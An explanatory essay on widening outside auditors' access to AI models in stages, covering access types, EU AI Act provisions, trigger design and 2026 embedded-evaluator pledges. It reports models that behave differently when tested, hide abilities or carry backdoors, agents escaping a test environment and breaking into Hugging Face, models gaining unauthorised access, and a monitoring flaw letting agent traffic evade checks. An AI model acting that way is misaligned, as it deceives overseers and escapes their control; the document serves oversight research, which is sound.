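# Widening an auditor's access to an AI model in stages, and recording which access produced the result

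## What an auditor can be given, and what it means to widen access in stages

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI model, or of how a company builds and runs one, against a standard. In an outside audit, the auditors do not work for the company. What they can find depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Some auditors can only send the model questions and read its answers; others can look at the numbers inside it, alter it, or read the company's records of how the model was developed. A staged audit starts with limited access and widens it when the audit meets a condition the parties stated beforehand.

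The practice is new. Casper, Ezell and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for it at the start of 2024 (*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). Two years later, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, still found no accepted framework for matching types of evaluation to types of access (*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, 2026).

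### The parties and their questions

The developer trains the model and controls all access to it, and the auditor tests it. The outside organisations that Hurel and colleagues list include Apollo Research, which looks for scheming (a model covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), METR, which measures how well models carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests. Governments also have their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

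A regulator may require the audit. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits its signatories to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define the term. The reader of the report, perhaps a legislator or a customer, has seen neither the model nor the evidence. Apollo Research sees this as one benefit of using an outside auditor, who can review sensitive internals and report only the conclusion. The reader then has to rely on the auditor's access as well as the auditor's judgement.

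Auditors investigate different questions. Some audits measure dangerous capability, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Others measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging work. These tendencies can stay hidden because, as Apollo Research points out, a model that can tell a test from real use may look benign in the test and behave differently afterwards. Auditors also attack a model's safeguards to learn whether they hold.

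Fairness audits compare groups of people. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses a standard measure, the gap between a model's average prediction for one group and its average for another: |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and A marks the group. An audit can also check a company's own account of its safety. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

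The access an auditor needs depends largely on the question being asked. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, notes that input and output data may be enough to detect unlawful discrimination, while commenters told the agency that judging the harm from malign use of advanced models may take much more. Simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues also found that the value of access varied with the question. Extra queries and computing power helped the auditor estimate fairness gaps more than a view of the model's insides did, but the level of access determined whether the auditor could catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

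### The parts of a model

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training has set, and a leading model has many billions of them. They stay fixed while people use the model, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes as it processes an input, so they change with every prompt.

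Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling procedure then picks one. An ordinary user sees the chosen token, while an auditor with access to token probabilities also sees how likely that token and some of the alternatives were.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, which changes the weights. Developers use it to make a model refuse harmful requests, among other things. Auditors use it to find out whether a model can still do what it was trained to refuse, and it often can. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

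A "helpful-only" model is a version without the training that teaches refusal. An auditor who tests only the ordinary version may be unable to tell whether the model can't do something or won't. The chain of thought is the text a reasoning model generates before its final answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in an earlier paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that it can help an auditor distinguish a refusal, or an apparent underperformance, from a true limit of ability. Developers often show customers only a summary of it, so an auditor may have to ask for the raw text. An auditor gets both kinds of access by querying the model, without access to the network itself.

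### Four kinds of access

With query (black-box) access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees its outputs. For example, the auditor can write several hundred disguised versions of a forbidden request and count how many the model complies with.

Internals access (grey-box) adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities or selected activations. Suppose a model would produce a particular harmful sentence once in 10,000 tries. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). If the interface returns probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, the auditor can feed in the sentence once and multiply its token probabilities to get the chance that the model produces it. This replaces a great deal of sampling, but only for wordings the auditor has thought of.

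Weight access (white-box) lets the auditor inspect or run computations on all the parameters, with or without holding a copy of them. This makes gradient-based attacks possible. The gradient, calculated backwards through the network, shows how each small change in the input would alter the output. A program can use it to build a string of characters that makes the safeguards fail. Such strings often look like gibberish to people, and Casper and colleagues argue that human testers, or searches that rely only on queries, would be very unlikely to find them.

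Development records (outside-the-box access) are the training data, code, logs, documents and internal test results, not the model itself. They let an auditor examine the company's own work. For example, the research organisation Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the company's internal alignment evaluations, to see how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked). Authors define the four kinds of access differently; some count fine-tuning as grey-box access and others as white-box.

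### Using a component, holding a copy, being told about it

The four kinds of access specify which part of the model or its history an auditor reaches, but not how. Discussions of access tend to conflate the different ways of reaching the same part.

An auditor can use a component without possessing it. For example, customers of OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 sent in examples, OpenAI changed the weights on its own servers, and the customers then queried the altered model without receiving its weights. Casper and colleagues describe a fuller version of this arrangement, which they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation on the weights but cannot copy them. They also describe a scheme in which auditors get a mock model and mock data to keep, develop their tests on those, and submit the finished tests for the developer to run on the real model and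 data.

Custody, meaning possession of a copy, is different from use and usually alarms developers more, but the two can be hard to tell apart. According to Casper and colleagues, a small subset of the weights is unlikely to reveal much, but certain products of weights and activations might let a recipient reconstruct parameters that the developer never handed over.

Being told something by the developer is weaker than either. When METR evaluated one of OpenAI's models in 2025, the company attested to METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. The attestation was useful, but METR had to take the company's word for it because it could not compare the two sets of results itself.

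| Component | The auditor uses it | The auditor holds a copy | The developer tells the auditor about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Runs a fine-tuning job on the developer's servers | Keeps the file on its own machines | Hears how many parameters the model has |
| Training data | Searches the dataset through a controlled interface | Takes the dataset away | Receives a list of excluded topics |
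| Internal test results | Reads the transcripts in a secure room | Keeps the transcripts | Receives a yes-or-no attestation |

An auditor who says only that it "had access to" the training data could mean any of the three.

### Why training data is on a separate branch

An auditor's access can widen from queries to internals to weights, with each level including the ones before it. For example, an auditor who can run any computation on the weights can also query the model and read its token probabilities. Access to the training data does not fit into this order.

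Training data does not fit into a sequence of access stages, because full access to the weights does not include it. The weights contain no list of the documents used in training, and the dataset does not describe what the model learned from them. The techniques that Casper and colleagues list for each kind of access do not overlap, since full control of the weights does not let an auditor evaluate the data, and the training records alone do not let an auditor test the model.

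Researchers have audited datasets without using a model. Casper and colleagues cite work by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, who found hateful and sexual material, including child-abuse material, in widely used training sets. But a dataset can't replace the model itself. In a January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues judge that a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that switches a model's behaviour, would be very hard to find through queries, even for an auditor with the full dataset.

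An auditor can have records without access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside investigators who came to OpenAI's offices afterwards analysed transcripts of what the agents had done but, as Goyal and colleagues note, could not query the main model involved. A plan for widening an auditor's access therefore has to specify whether it means more access to the model or to the company's files.

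### The four parts of a staged audit

The idea behind staging predates the current debate. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, discussed giving outside researchers "minimal sufficient access" through controlled channels, meaning only as much access as their research requires. A staged audit applies this idea over time, since what an audit requires may become clear only once it is under way.

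An agreement to widen access in stages has four parts: a starting level, a trigger, a next level, and someone who decides whether the trigger has occurred. The starting level is the access the auditor has on the first day. The trigger is the finding or condition that justifies moving to the next level. It will often be a suspicious test result, but it could also be an incident after release. The next level should be specific, because a promise of "further access" leaves the auditor and developer to negotiate what that access includes. If the agreement doesn't name who decides, the developer decides by default, since it controls the systems.

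Suppose a developer states that its new model cannot give useful help with breaking into computer networks. The auditor starts with query access and 400 intrusion tasks, each worded once like an exam question and once like a message from an engineer at work. Under the contract, if the model's success rates on the two wordings differ by more than 10 percentage points, the auditor may also read activations from selected layers of the model. A panel of three, which the developer and the auditor appointed jointly, decides whether this condition is met.

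The model solves 6 percent of the tasks in the exam wording and 31 percent in the engineer's wording, and the panel approves internals access. The auditor uses other prompts to train a small classifier that estimates from the activations how strongly the model represents a prompt as a test. The classifier's scores on the 400 tasks predict where the model fails. This correlation is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the tasks. The contract still makes it the second trigger, so the panel approves weight access on the developer's own servers. There the auditor fine-tunes the model on 50 solved exam tasks, too few to teach the skill from scratch, and success on the remaining exam tasks rises to 30 percent. The model therefore already had the ability, and the developer's statement was wrong.

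To find out why it was wrong, the auditor turns to the other branch and asks for the examples the developer used in safety training. The panel agrees. Nearly all of the examples are in exam form. The model had learned to fail at exams about hacking and had learned nothing about engineers, which explains the result without assuming that anyone meant to mislead the auditor.

If the model had solved 6 percent of the tasks in both wordings, the audit would have ended at the first stage. That could have been the correct outcome, or it could have been a false negative, where the audit misses a defect that is present. Much of the disagreement about staging is over how often that would happen.

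One position is that an audit should start with queries and that the auditor should gain deeper access only if the findings justify it, so that the developer exposes no more than necessary. Casper and colleagues argue instead that serious audits need deep access from the start because shallow testing misses too much, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) takes this position further. Others would set the level of access in advance according to the risk a model poses. Charnock and colleagues do this in their January paper, with three levels ranging from query access to weight access.

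Auditors have usually had query access. Charnock and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026 and found that most third-party evaluations had tested checkpoints (saved versions of a model) through an API, the interface through which outside software sends requests to a model. Some developers have begun to host embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as the first participants.

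## The case for starting with queries and asking for more only on evidence

Some developers choose to host embedded evaluators, but more often a developer would rather keep its model closed, and an auditor who wants to look inside has to give a reason. The argument for a staged audit is that this reason should come from what the auditor can or can't learn by querying the model.

### Why begin with less

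Deep access exposes a model's weights and training data, which a developer cannot take back. The data can include the private messages or medical records of people who have no say in the audit. Goyal and colleagues report that companies resist access to protect both trade secrets and privacy. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of security risk in outside evaluation, including model theft, compromised credentials and access that outlasts the audit. Even Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who want auditors to have more access, count model theft and data exfiltration among the dangers of remote evaluation in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*.

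Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use even an ordinary API to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model. But a developer that sells its model already runs those risks with every customer, so an auditor's account adds little. Giving an auditor the weights or the training data would add new risks, because outsiders normally have neither.

A developer can also widen an auditor's access later, but it can't take back what the auditor has learned from reading a training set. Starting with little access therefore keeps the choice open while neither side knows how much the audit will need.

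Starting with queries is worthwhile because outputs can settle many questions, particularly where the output is itself the harm. If a lending model offers women worse terms than equally qualified men, that is a harm regardless of the model's weights. In simulated fairness audits by Goyal and colleagues, queries and computing power mattered more than access to the internals. The audits used 1,650 small classifiers with known fairness gaps, and a second network, called a probe, estimated each gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

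They call such resources fungible, meaning that an auditor can sometimes reach the same accuracy with less access and more queries or computing power. The auditor can therefore ask for more of these before asking for the weights. However, the classifiers took only five input features, making them far simpler than a language model, and access was decisive in the experiment where the developer falsified its model's responses.

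Tlaie and Farrell sort common tests by the access they need. Red-teaming (attacking a model's safeguards with hostile prompts) and testing on unfamiliar kinds of data need only queries, while fine-tuning tests and most work on the model's internal representations need more. Tlaie and Farrell don't think queries are enough, and liken most outside evaluation to asking a machine whether it is safe. Still, a fair amount of the useful testing they list needs only queries.

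These points share the principle of proportionality, that an intrusion should be no greater than its purpose requires. Lawyers usually ask whether a measure serves its aim, whether something milder would serve it as well, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. Security engineers use a similar principle, "least privilege", which gives each person only the access their job requires. Hurel and colleagues base their proposed controls on it. A staged audit produces evidence on whether more limited access would be enough, because the auditor has tried it and can show where it fell short.

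Proportionality supports staging access only where the two sides don't know whether a question needs the weights, and where testing is a reasonable way to find out. If both sides know on the first day that it does, immediate access to the weights is proportionate.

The remaining premise is that an auditor with evidence can bargain better for access. An auditor who asks for the weights at the outset will be asked why, and "we might find something" is a weak answer. Under a contract like the one in the hacking example, the auditor can instead point to a large enough gap between two test scores, which entitles the auditor to see the activations. Once the auditor shows that gap, the developer can refuse only by breaking the contract. The same clause protects the developer from open-ended searches, since an auditor who cannot show the gap has no claim to the activations. This is a prediction about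 how companies behave, and it depends on who settles disagreements about the gap. A developer in a strong position may also decline to sign such a contract.

### Escalation in the EU AI Act

The EU has put a version of this reasoning into law in its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of its main access provisions.

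**Notified bodies and trained models.** Some high-risk systems need a certificate from a notified body before the provider (roughly, the developer) may sell them. A notified body is an independent testing organisation, often a private company, that a national authority designates. It is the third-party auditor in this part of the Act. The European Commission's text of *Annex VII* sets the order in which it gains access.

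The body starts with the technical documentation. Under point 4.3 it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and only as far as its task requires. Point 4.4 lets it demand further evidence or tests from the provider, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body runs its own. Point 4.5 gives it access to the trained model, including the relevant parameters, if it makes a reasoned request, the access is necessary for judging whether the system conforms to the Act, and all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". The body does not have to suspect a defect. A provider that refuses presumably puts its certificate at risk, since the body would have to certify something it could not verify.

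Under the annex, training data comes near the beginning, the body's own tests come later, and the parameters come last, which isn't quite the order that advocates of staging have in mind. The annex is a precedent for widening access on evidence, but not for starting with queries.

It is also narrow in scope and untested. Of the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, the new codes for notified bodies cover only biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. For AI in products such as medical devices, the European Parliament and Council kept points 4.3 to 4.5 as part of the product's own assessment. The requirements that a notified body would check apply from 2 December 2027 to the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, nobody will know how strictly these bodies interpret "exhausted".

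**Public authorities and source code.** Once a high-risk system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities take over. These are public regulators, such as the financial supervisor where a bank uses the system. *Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives them full access to the documentation and data sets, again limited to what their task requires. Paragraph 13 adds the source code, on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess conformity and checks based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

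A notified body must exhaust the alternatives and also show that they fell short, but the "or" means that an authority needs to do only one of the two. On a plain reading, an authority that can show early on that the documents will never answer its question need not work through the rest. The authority also gains a different kind of access, to source code, which is the program that trains or runs a model and does not contain the weights. It has powers outside paragraph 13 too, because the EU's general regulation on market surveillance applies wherever the AI Act has no specific rule, as Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou explain in *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market* (2025).

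The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the same powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. With some exceptions, the 2026 amendments make the Office the sole supervisor of those systems and set out its powers in more detail. The European Parliament and Council specified that the Office can open an investigation on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach, and can use its powers on its own initiative even before it opens one. If the Office needs a court's permission to inspect a company's premises, the national judge assesses proportionality by checking that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and can ask what grounds the Office has for its suspicion and how serious the suspected breach is.

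For general-purpose models, the European Commission begins with documents. Under *Article 91*, in the Commission's text, it can request the documentation the provider has to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and must mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the next step, an evaluation of the model itself, on two grounds. The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is "insufficient". It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, even if it hasn't found the documents inadequate, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under the Commission's text of *Article 90*, the panel can issue such an alert if it suspects that a model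 poses a concrete risk. The unofficial edition of *Article 92* at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the power as applying from 2 August 2026.

Once an evaluation begins, the law sets no further stages, so the European Commission doesn't have to try an API before requesting wider access. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to specify the means, components and time limit of the access it wants, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It can include an API, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can reach.

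| Provision | Who gains access | What opens | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex VII, point 4.5 | Notified bodies, as third-party auditors | Trained model and relevant parameters | All other reasonable means, used up and insufficient |
| Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authorities; the AI Office for systems it supervises | Source code | Checks on data and documents, used up or insufficient |
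| Article 91 | The Commission | Documents and information | A request with a stated legal basis and purpose |
| Article 92(1)(a) | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, by API or deeper means | Insufficient information under Article 91 |
| Article 92(1)(b) | The Commission, or experts it appoints | The model, by API or deeper means | A systemic risk to investigate, in particular after an alert |

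The experts in the last two rows may come from outside government, but they act on the Commission's behalf and with its powers. An evaluator that works with a developer by voluntary agreement, as METR does, has no right of access under any row. Its access depends on that agreement and on whatever the developer has promised under the EU's Code of Practice.

### What should count as a trigger

A contract has to be more specific than "insufficient". Suppose a company offers a group of hospitals a model that answers patients' questions, and an auditor with query access has to check the company's claims about it. At least five kinds of event could justify a request for more access.

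Suppose a company claims that its model never recommends a dangerous combination of drugs. The auditor sends 2,000 questions, and 14 of the model's answers recommend one. This shows that the claim is false, so the auditor needs no further access to test it. The company can retrain the model and the auditor can repeat the test. The auditor needs deeper access only to answer a new question, such as why the model does this, or whether retraining removed the fault or only stopped it from appearing in answers to these 2,000 questions. A contract that treats a positive finding as a trigger for deeper access should say which question that access is meant to answer.

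Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 questions through its audit account and the same 1,000 through an ordinary customer's account. The model gives the correct warning 99 percent of the time to the auditor and 93 percent of the time to the customer. The difference is about seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The company may have updated the model between the two runs, or it may have given the auditor a better-behaved version. The deployment logs would show which, so the auditor's next request should be for development records. Access to the weights would be of little help.

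This trigger needs a threshold and a list of comparisons, both agreed in advance. An auditor who makes 100 comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance level should expect about five false positives even if the model has no inconsistencies.

Suppose the company makes a more careful claim, that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and the auditor finds no dangerous answers in 2,000. When a test finds no failures in n independent tries, the auditor can have 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is 3/2,000, or about 1 in 667. The result is inconclusive because it is consistent with the company's claim but also with a rate of dangerous answers about fifteen times the company's limit.

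The cheapest remedy for an inconclusive result is more queries. With 30,000 clean answers, the auditor could support the claim without deeper access, provided the questions resemble those patients ask. An inconclusive result therefore justifies deeper access only if more testing at the current level of access would not resolve it or would cost too much.

An auditor has reason to ask for more access when outputs cannot verify a claim. The company states that it trained the model on no records from these hospitals. The statement is false if the model recites a patient's file, but the auditor learns little if it never does, since a model can train on a document without repeating it. With access to some internal signals, the auditor could run a membership inference test, which estimates whether a particular text was in the training data, but would have to run it on one record after another. The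 direct check is to search the training data. This reason exists before the auditor sends any queries, so a staged audit of such a claim begins with access to the training data.

**A serious incident.** Suppose that after release, a patient follows the model's advice and is badly hurt. This trigger does not depend on the audit's findings, so it works even if the model passed every test. However, it works only after the harm, and it depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's mandatory reporting rules did not apply. As Goyal and colleagues explain, the state's SB 53 limits that duty to incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An audit contract that used the same definition would have kept the auditor at the first stage of access.

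### A defect, or a question the auditor cannot answer

Some of these events are evidence that the model has a defect, and others that the auditor can't answer the question with their current access. People who favour "escalation on evidence" may mean either kind of evidence, and the two lead to very different audits.

Suppose the drug example involves 100 models. Each model's developer claims that it gives fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 10,000, and the contracts cap the auditor at 2,000 queries per model. Ninety-five of the models are sound and give a dangerous answer once in a million queries. The other five are faulty and give one in every 500.

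Under a defect trigger, a single dangerous answer moves the audit to the next stage. Each faulty model gives about four dangerous answers on average, and has about a 2 percent chance of giving none. The 95 sound models together would give about 0.2 dangerous answers on average. So about five audits go further, nearly all of them on faulty models.

Under an insufficiency trigger, the next stage opens when the auditor can neither confirm nor refute the claim. Audits of faulty models mostly end before then because four dangerous answers in 2,000 are enough to refute the claim, but audits of sound models continue because 2,000 clean answers cannot confirm a rate of 1 in 10,000. Around 95 audits go further, nearly all of them on sound models. Although the test in this example catches almost every faulty model, the insufficiency trigger escalates about nineteen times as often as a trigger that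 requires evidence of a fault.

Most of the EU's conditions for wider access depend on whether earlier checks were enough. This is true of Annex VII, Article 74(13) and the compliance route in Article 92, none of which requires suspicion. A qualified alert and the AI Office's "reasonable grounds to suspect" are closer to conditions triggered by a defect.

The two arguments for staging support different triggers. The argument from secrecy supports a defect trigger, which would leave the 95 sound models closed. The argument from proportionality supports an insufficiency trigger, because the auditor's need justifies an intrusion even when the developer has done nothing wrong. An advocate who relies on both arguments has to say which takes priority. Annex VII's requirement to exhaust other means offers a partial compromise, because the auditor has to try less intrusive options first. If the developers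 in the example raised the query cap to 30,000, almost none of the sound models would have to be opened.

### What the first stage has to deliver

A defect trigger works only if the defect affects the model's outputs and the auditor sends queries that expose it. The model must also behave the same under test as in use, and the developer must connect the auditor to the model it actually sells. If any of these conditions fails, the auditor may miss the defect and so never qualify for the access that would have revealed it.

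An insufficiency trigger requires less evidence from the model, but the auditor has to know what the tests could not have detected. For the rate of dangerous answers, the auditor can calculate that limit with simple arithmetic. For a backdoor, the auditor would have to estimate how likely its prompts were to include the phrase that activates it, which nobody outside the company has seen. An auditor who overestimates that chance will stop too soon.

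Both versions also assume there is time for a second stage. The developer has to have the next level of access ready, with security arrangements in place, and the auditor has to have time to use it before release. If the contract allows three weeks before release and the queries take all three, an auditor who meets the trigger can't use the wider access until after the model is released.

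## The case for deep access from the start

People who want auditors to have deep access from the start expect that some of the worst defects would never trigger wider access under a staged approach. Casper and colleagues first made this case in full in 2024.

### What an auditor can't learn from outputs

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, and many real prompts are thousands of tokens long. The auditor therefore has to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues argue that guessing works badly for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They add that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model.

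Even the 30,000 clean answers in the hospital example would not set an upper bound on what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker searches for wording that makes the model fail rather than asking what patients ask.

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor needs more than queries, even when the model runs only on the developer's servers and attackers have nothing but queries themselves. They reason that gradients make the search for faults much more efficient, and that an auditor with three weeks needs that efficiency more than an attacker with no deadline. They also point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on an openly available model and then worked on the closed ones. This example also slightly supports the case for query-only access, because an auditor with only queries can use the same method.

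Query access also keeps the auditor from testing the parts of a system separately. Many chatbots run behind filters that block harmful requests before the model receives them. Imagine two chatbots that each comply with 8 out of 1,000 harmful requests. In one, the filter blocks 980 requests and the model complies with 40 percent of the 20 that get through. In the other, the filter blocks only 200, and the model complies with 1 percent of the remaining 800. An auditor who can only send queries gets the same score for both. If a business customer runs each model without its filter, the first complies with about 400 of the requests and the second with about 10.

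Outputs can mislead an auditor about why a model behaves as it does. Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning is still biased. A lending model might use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, yet show no gap between ethnic groups in a test sample where the postcodes happen to balance out. Asking a language model for its reasons doesn't help much, because its explanations tend not to match how it reached the decision. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the fault. So even where the output is the harm, querying the model only shows how it behaves on the kinds of case the auditor tries.

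Weight access can offer some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. An auditor limited to queries can only collect more answers that don't pander. But if no classifier could predict from the model's internals whether a user had seemed conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. In practice this test would seldom clear a capable model, because its activations will usually reflect what the user has said whether or not it panders. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect, and in 2024 they described thorough analysis of large models as an unsolved problem.

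They also argue for giving the auditor development records. A fine-tuning test needs code and settings that can take weeks or months to get right, and the developer already has them. Internal test results show the auditor what the company has already tested. A shortcut in the company's methods, such as using an unrepresentative group of human raters, suggests which biases to test for. An auditor who receives these records only after the first stage has to choose that stage's queries without them.

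Casper and colleagues conclude that if people want more scrutiny, auditors should have more access. Someone who favours staging could accept every step so far, since a staged audit also gives auditors access to the weights when the evidence calls for it. To show that deep access has to come first, its advocates need to show that the earlier stages may never produce that evidence.

### An argument against staging itself

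Someone could slip examples into a coding model's training data so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. An auditor might then send the model 10,000 programming tasks, none containing the phrase, and get sound code every time. Suppose the contract requires a sign that something is wrong before the auditor can see the training data or the weights. The only signs are in the training data and perhaps in the weights, so the auditor would need the access to justify asking for it.

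Under a defect trigger, a staged audit can't confirm more defective models than its first stage flags, however good the later stages are. Let s₁ be the first stage's sensitivity, the share of defective models it flags, and let s₂ be the share of those flagged models in which the later stages confirm the defect. The whole audit then confirms s₁ × s₂ of the defective models. If queries flag 60 percent of the models with some defect and weight access confirms 90 percent of those, the staged audit confirms 54 percent. Weight access from the start would confirm 90 percent, provided it works as well on the models that queries miss. If queries flag only 2 percent of the models with a defect, the staged audit confirms 1.8 percent at the same 90 percent confirmation rate.

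There are three ways to avoid requiring evidence that only deeper access can provide, but each has a drawback. An insufficiency trigger grants deeper access when the auditor shows that the current access can't answer the question, but for a backdoor the auditor can show this before sending any queries, so the first stage is unnecessary. A contract could open a random share of models to deeper inspection regardless of the query results, which would catch some hidden defects but also give auditors deeper access to some sound models. An incident or an employee's warning can provide evidence from outside the audit, but the auditor can't count on either.

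The argument applies to backdoors, to abilities that a model suppresses when it detects a test, and to faults in the company's own controls, but not to bias that shows in a lending model's offers. How much it counts against staging depends on how many serious defects queries fail to reveal, which only experiments can establish.

### From the model to the company

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about auditing a model. By 2026, AI companies were using unreleased models as agents in their own research, and the case for access had widened to include auditing the company. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint shortly before release is too late for some of the most severe risks. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor while still in internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development than any such test. Charnock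 and colleagues report similar incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Much depends on how well a company monitors its own agents. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring during three weeks at the company. Changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read as they run, made Anthropic's system misclassify traffic from internal agents, and its monitors became much less likely to check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only query the model would have seen no sign of the flaw, because it wasn't in the model. A developer could build a replica of such a system for remote testers, but the original keeps changing, and outsiders would find it hard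 to check that the replica matched.

### The commitments of September 2026

These concerns led to public promises after the Hugging Face incident. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to it whatever other companies did. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the commitment on 12 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

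Amodei wanted evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The proposal was the first step in a plan to slow the development of AI, and he presented it as the way to verify any promise to slow down. Evaluators could not verify such a promise by querying a model, because its answers don't show how fast its developer is training the next one.

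On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that test AI systems, published its terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Stephen Casper, the first author of the 2024 paper.

The signatories ask for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees. Evaluators would use the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, and would talk to relevant staff one to one. The signatories make an exception for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Whether this standard includes access to the model's weights depends on what access the company gives its own staff. If its risk assessors can't run computations on the weights, an outside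 evaluator can't use the standard to demand that access.

The signatories want evaluators to publish their findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions for reasons such as privacy, security and intellectual property. They also want evaluators to be able to speak to the company's board without going through management. To protect evaluators from retaliation, the signatories ask for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that continues after a critical report. They would also bar companies from owning or governing an evaluator, doing other significant business with it, or making its pay depend on what it finds.

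The first arrangements at OpenAI gave evaluators less than this. On 22 September, Constantin reported in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that the company had named no partner and set no access terms. When the pilots followed in November, Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

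Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce may request more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In practice, the promise of deep access from the start has become close to a staged audit, though one that begins well beyond ordinary queries. Apollo Research had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedding might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has also started working with embedded evaluators, and he proposes making them part of any law on frontier AI.

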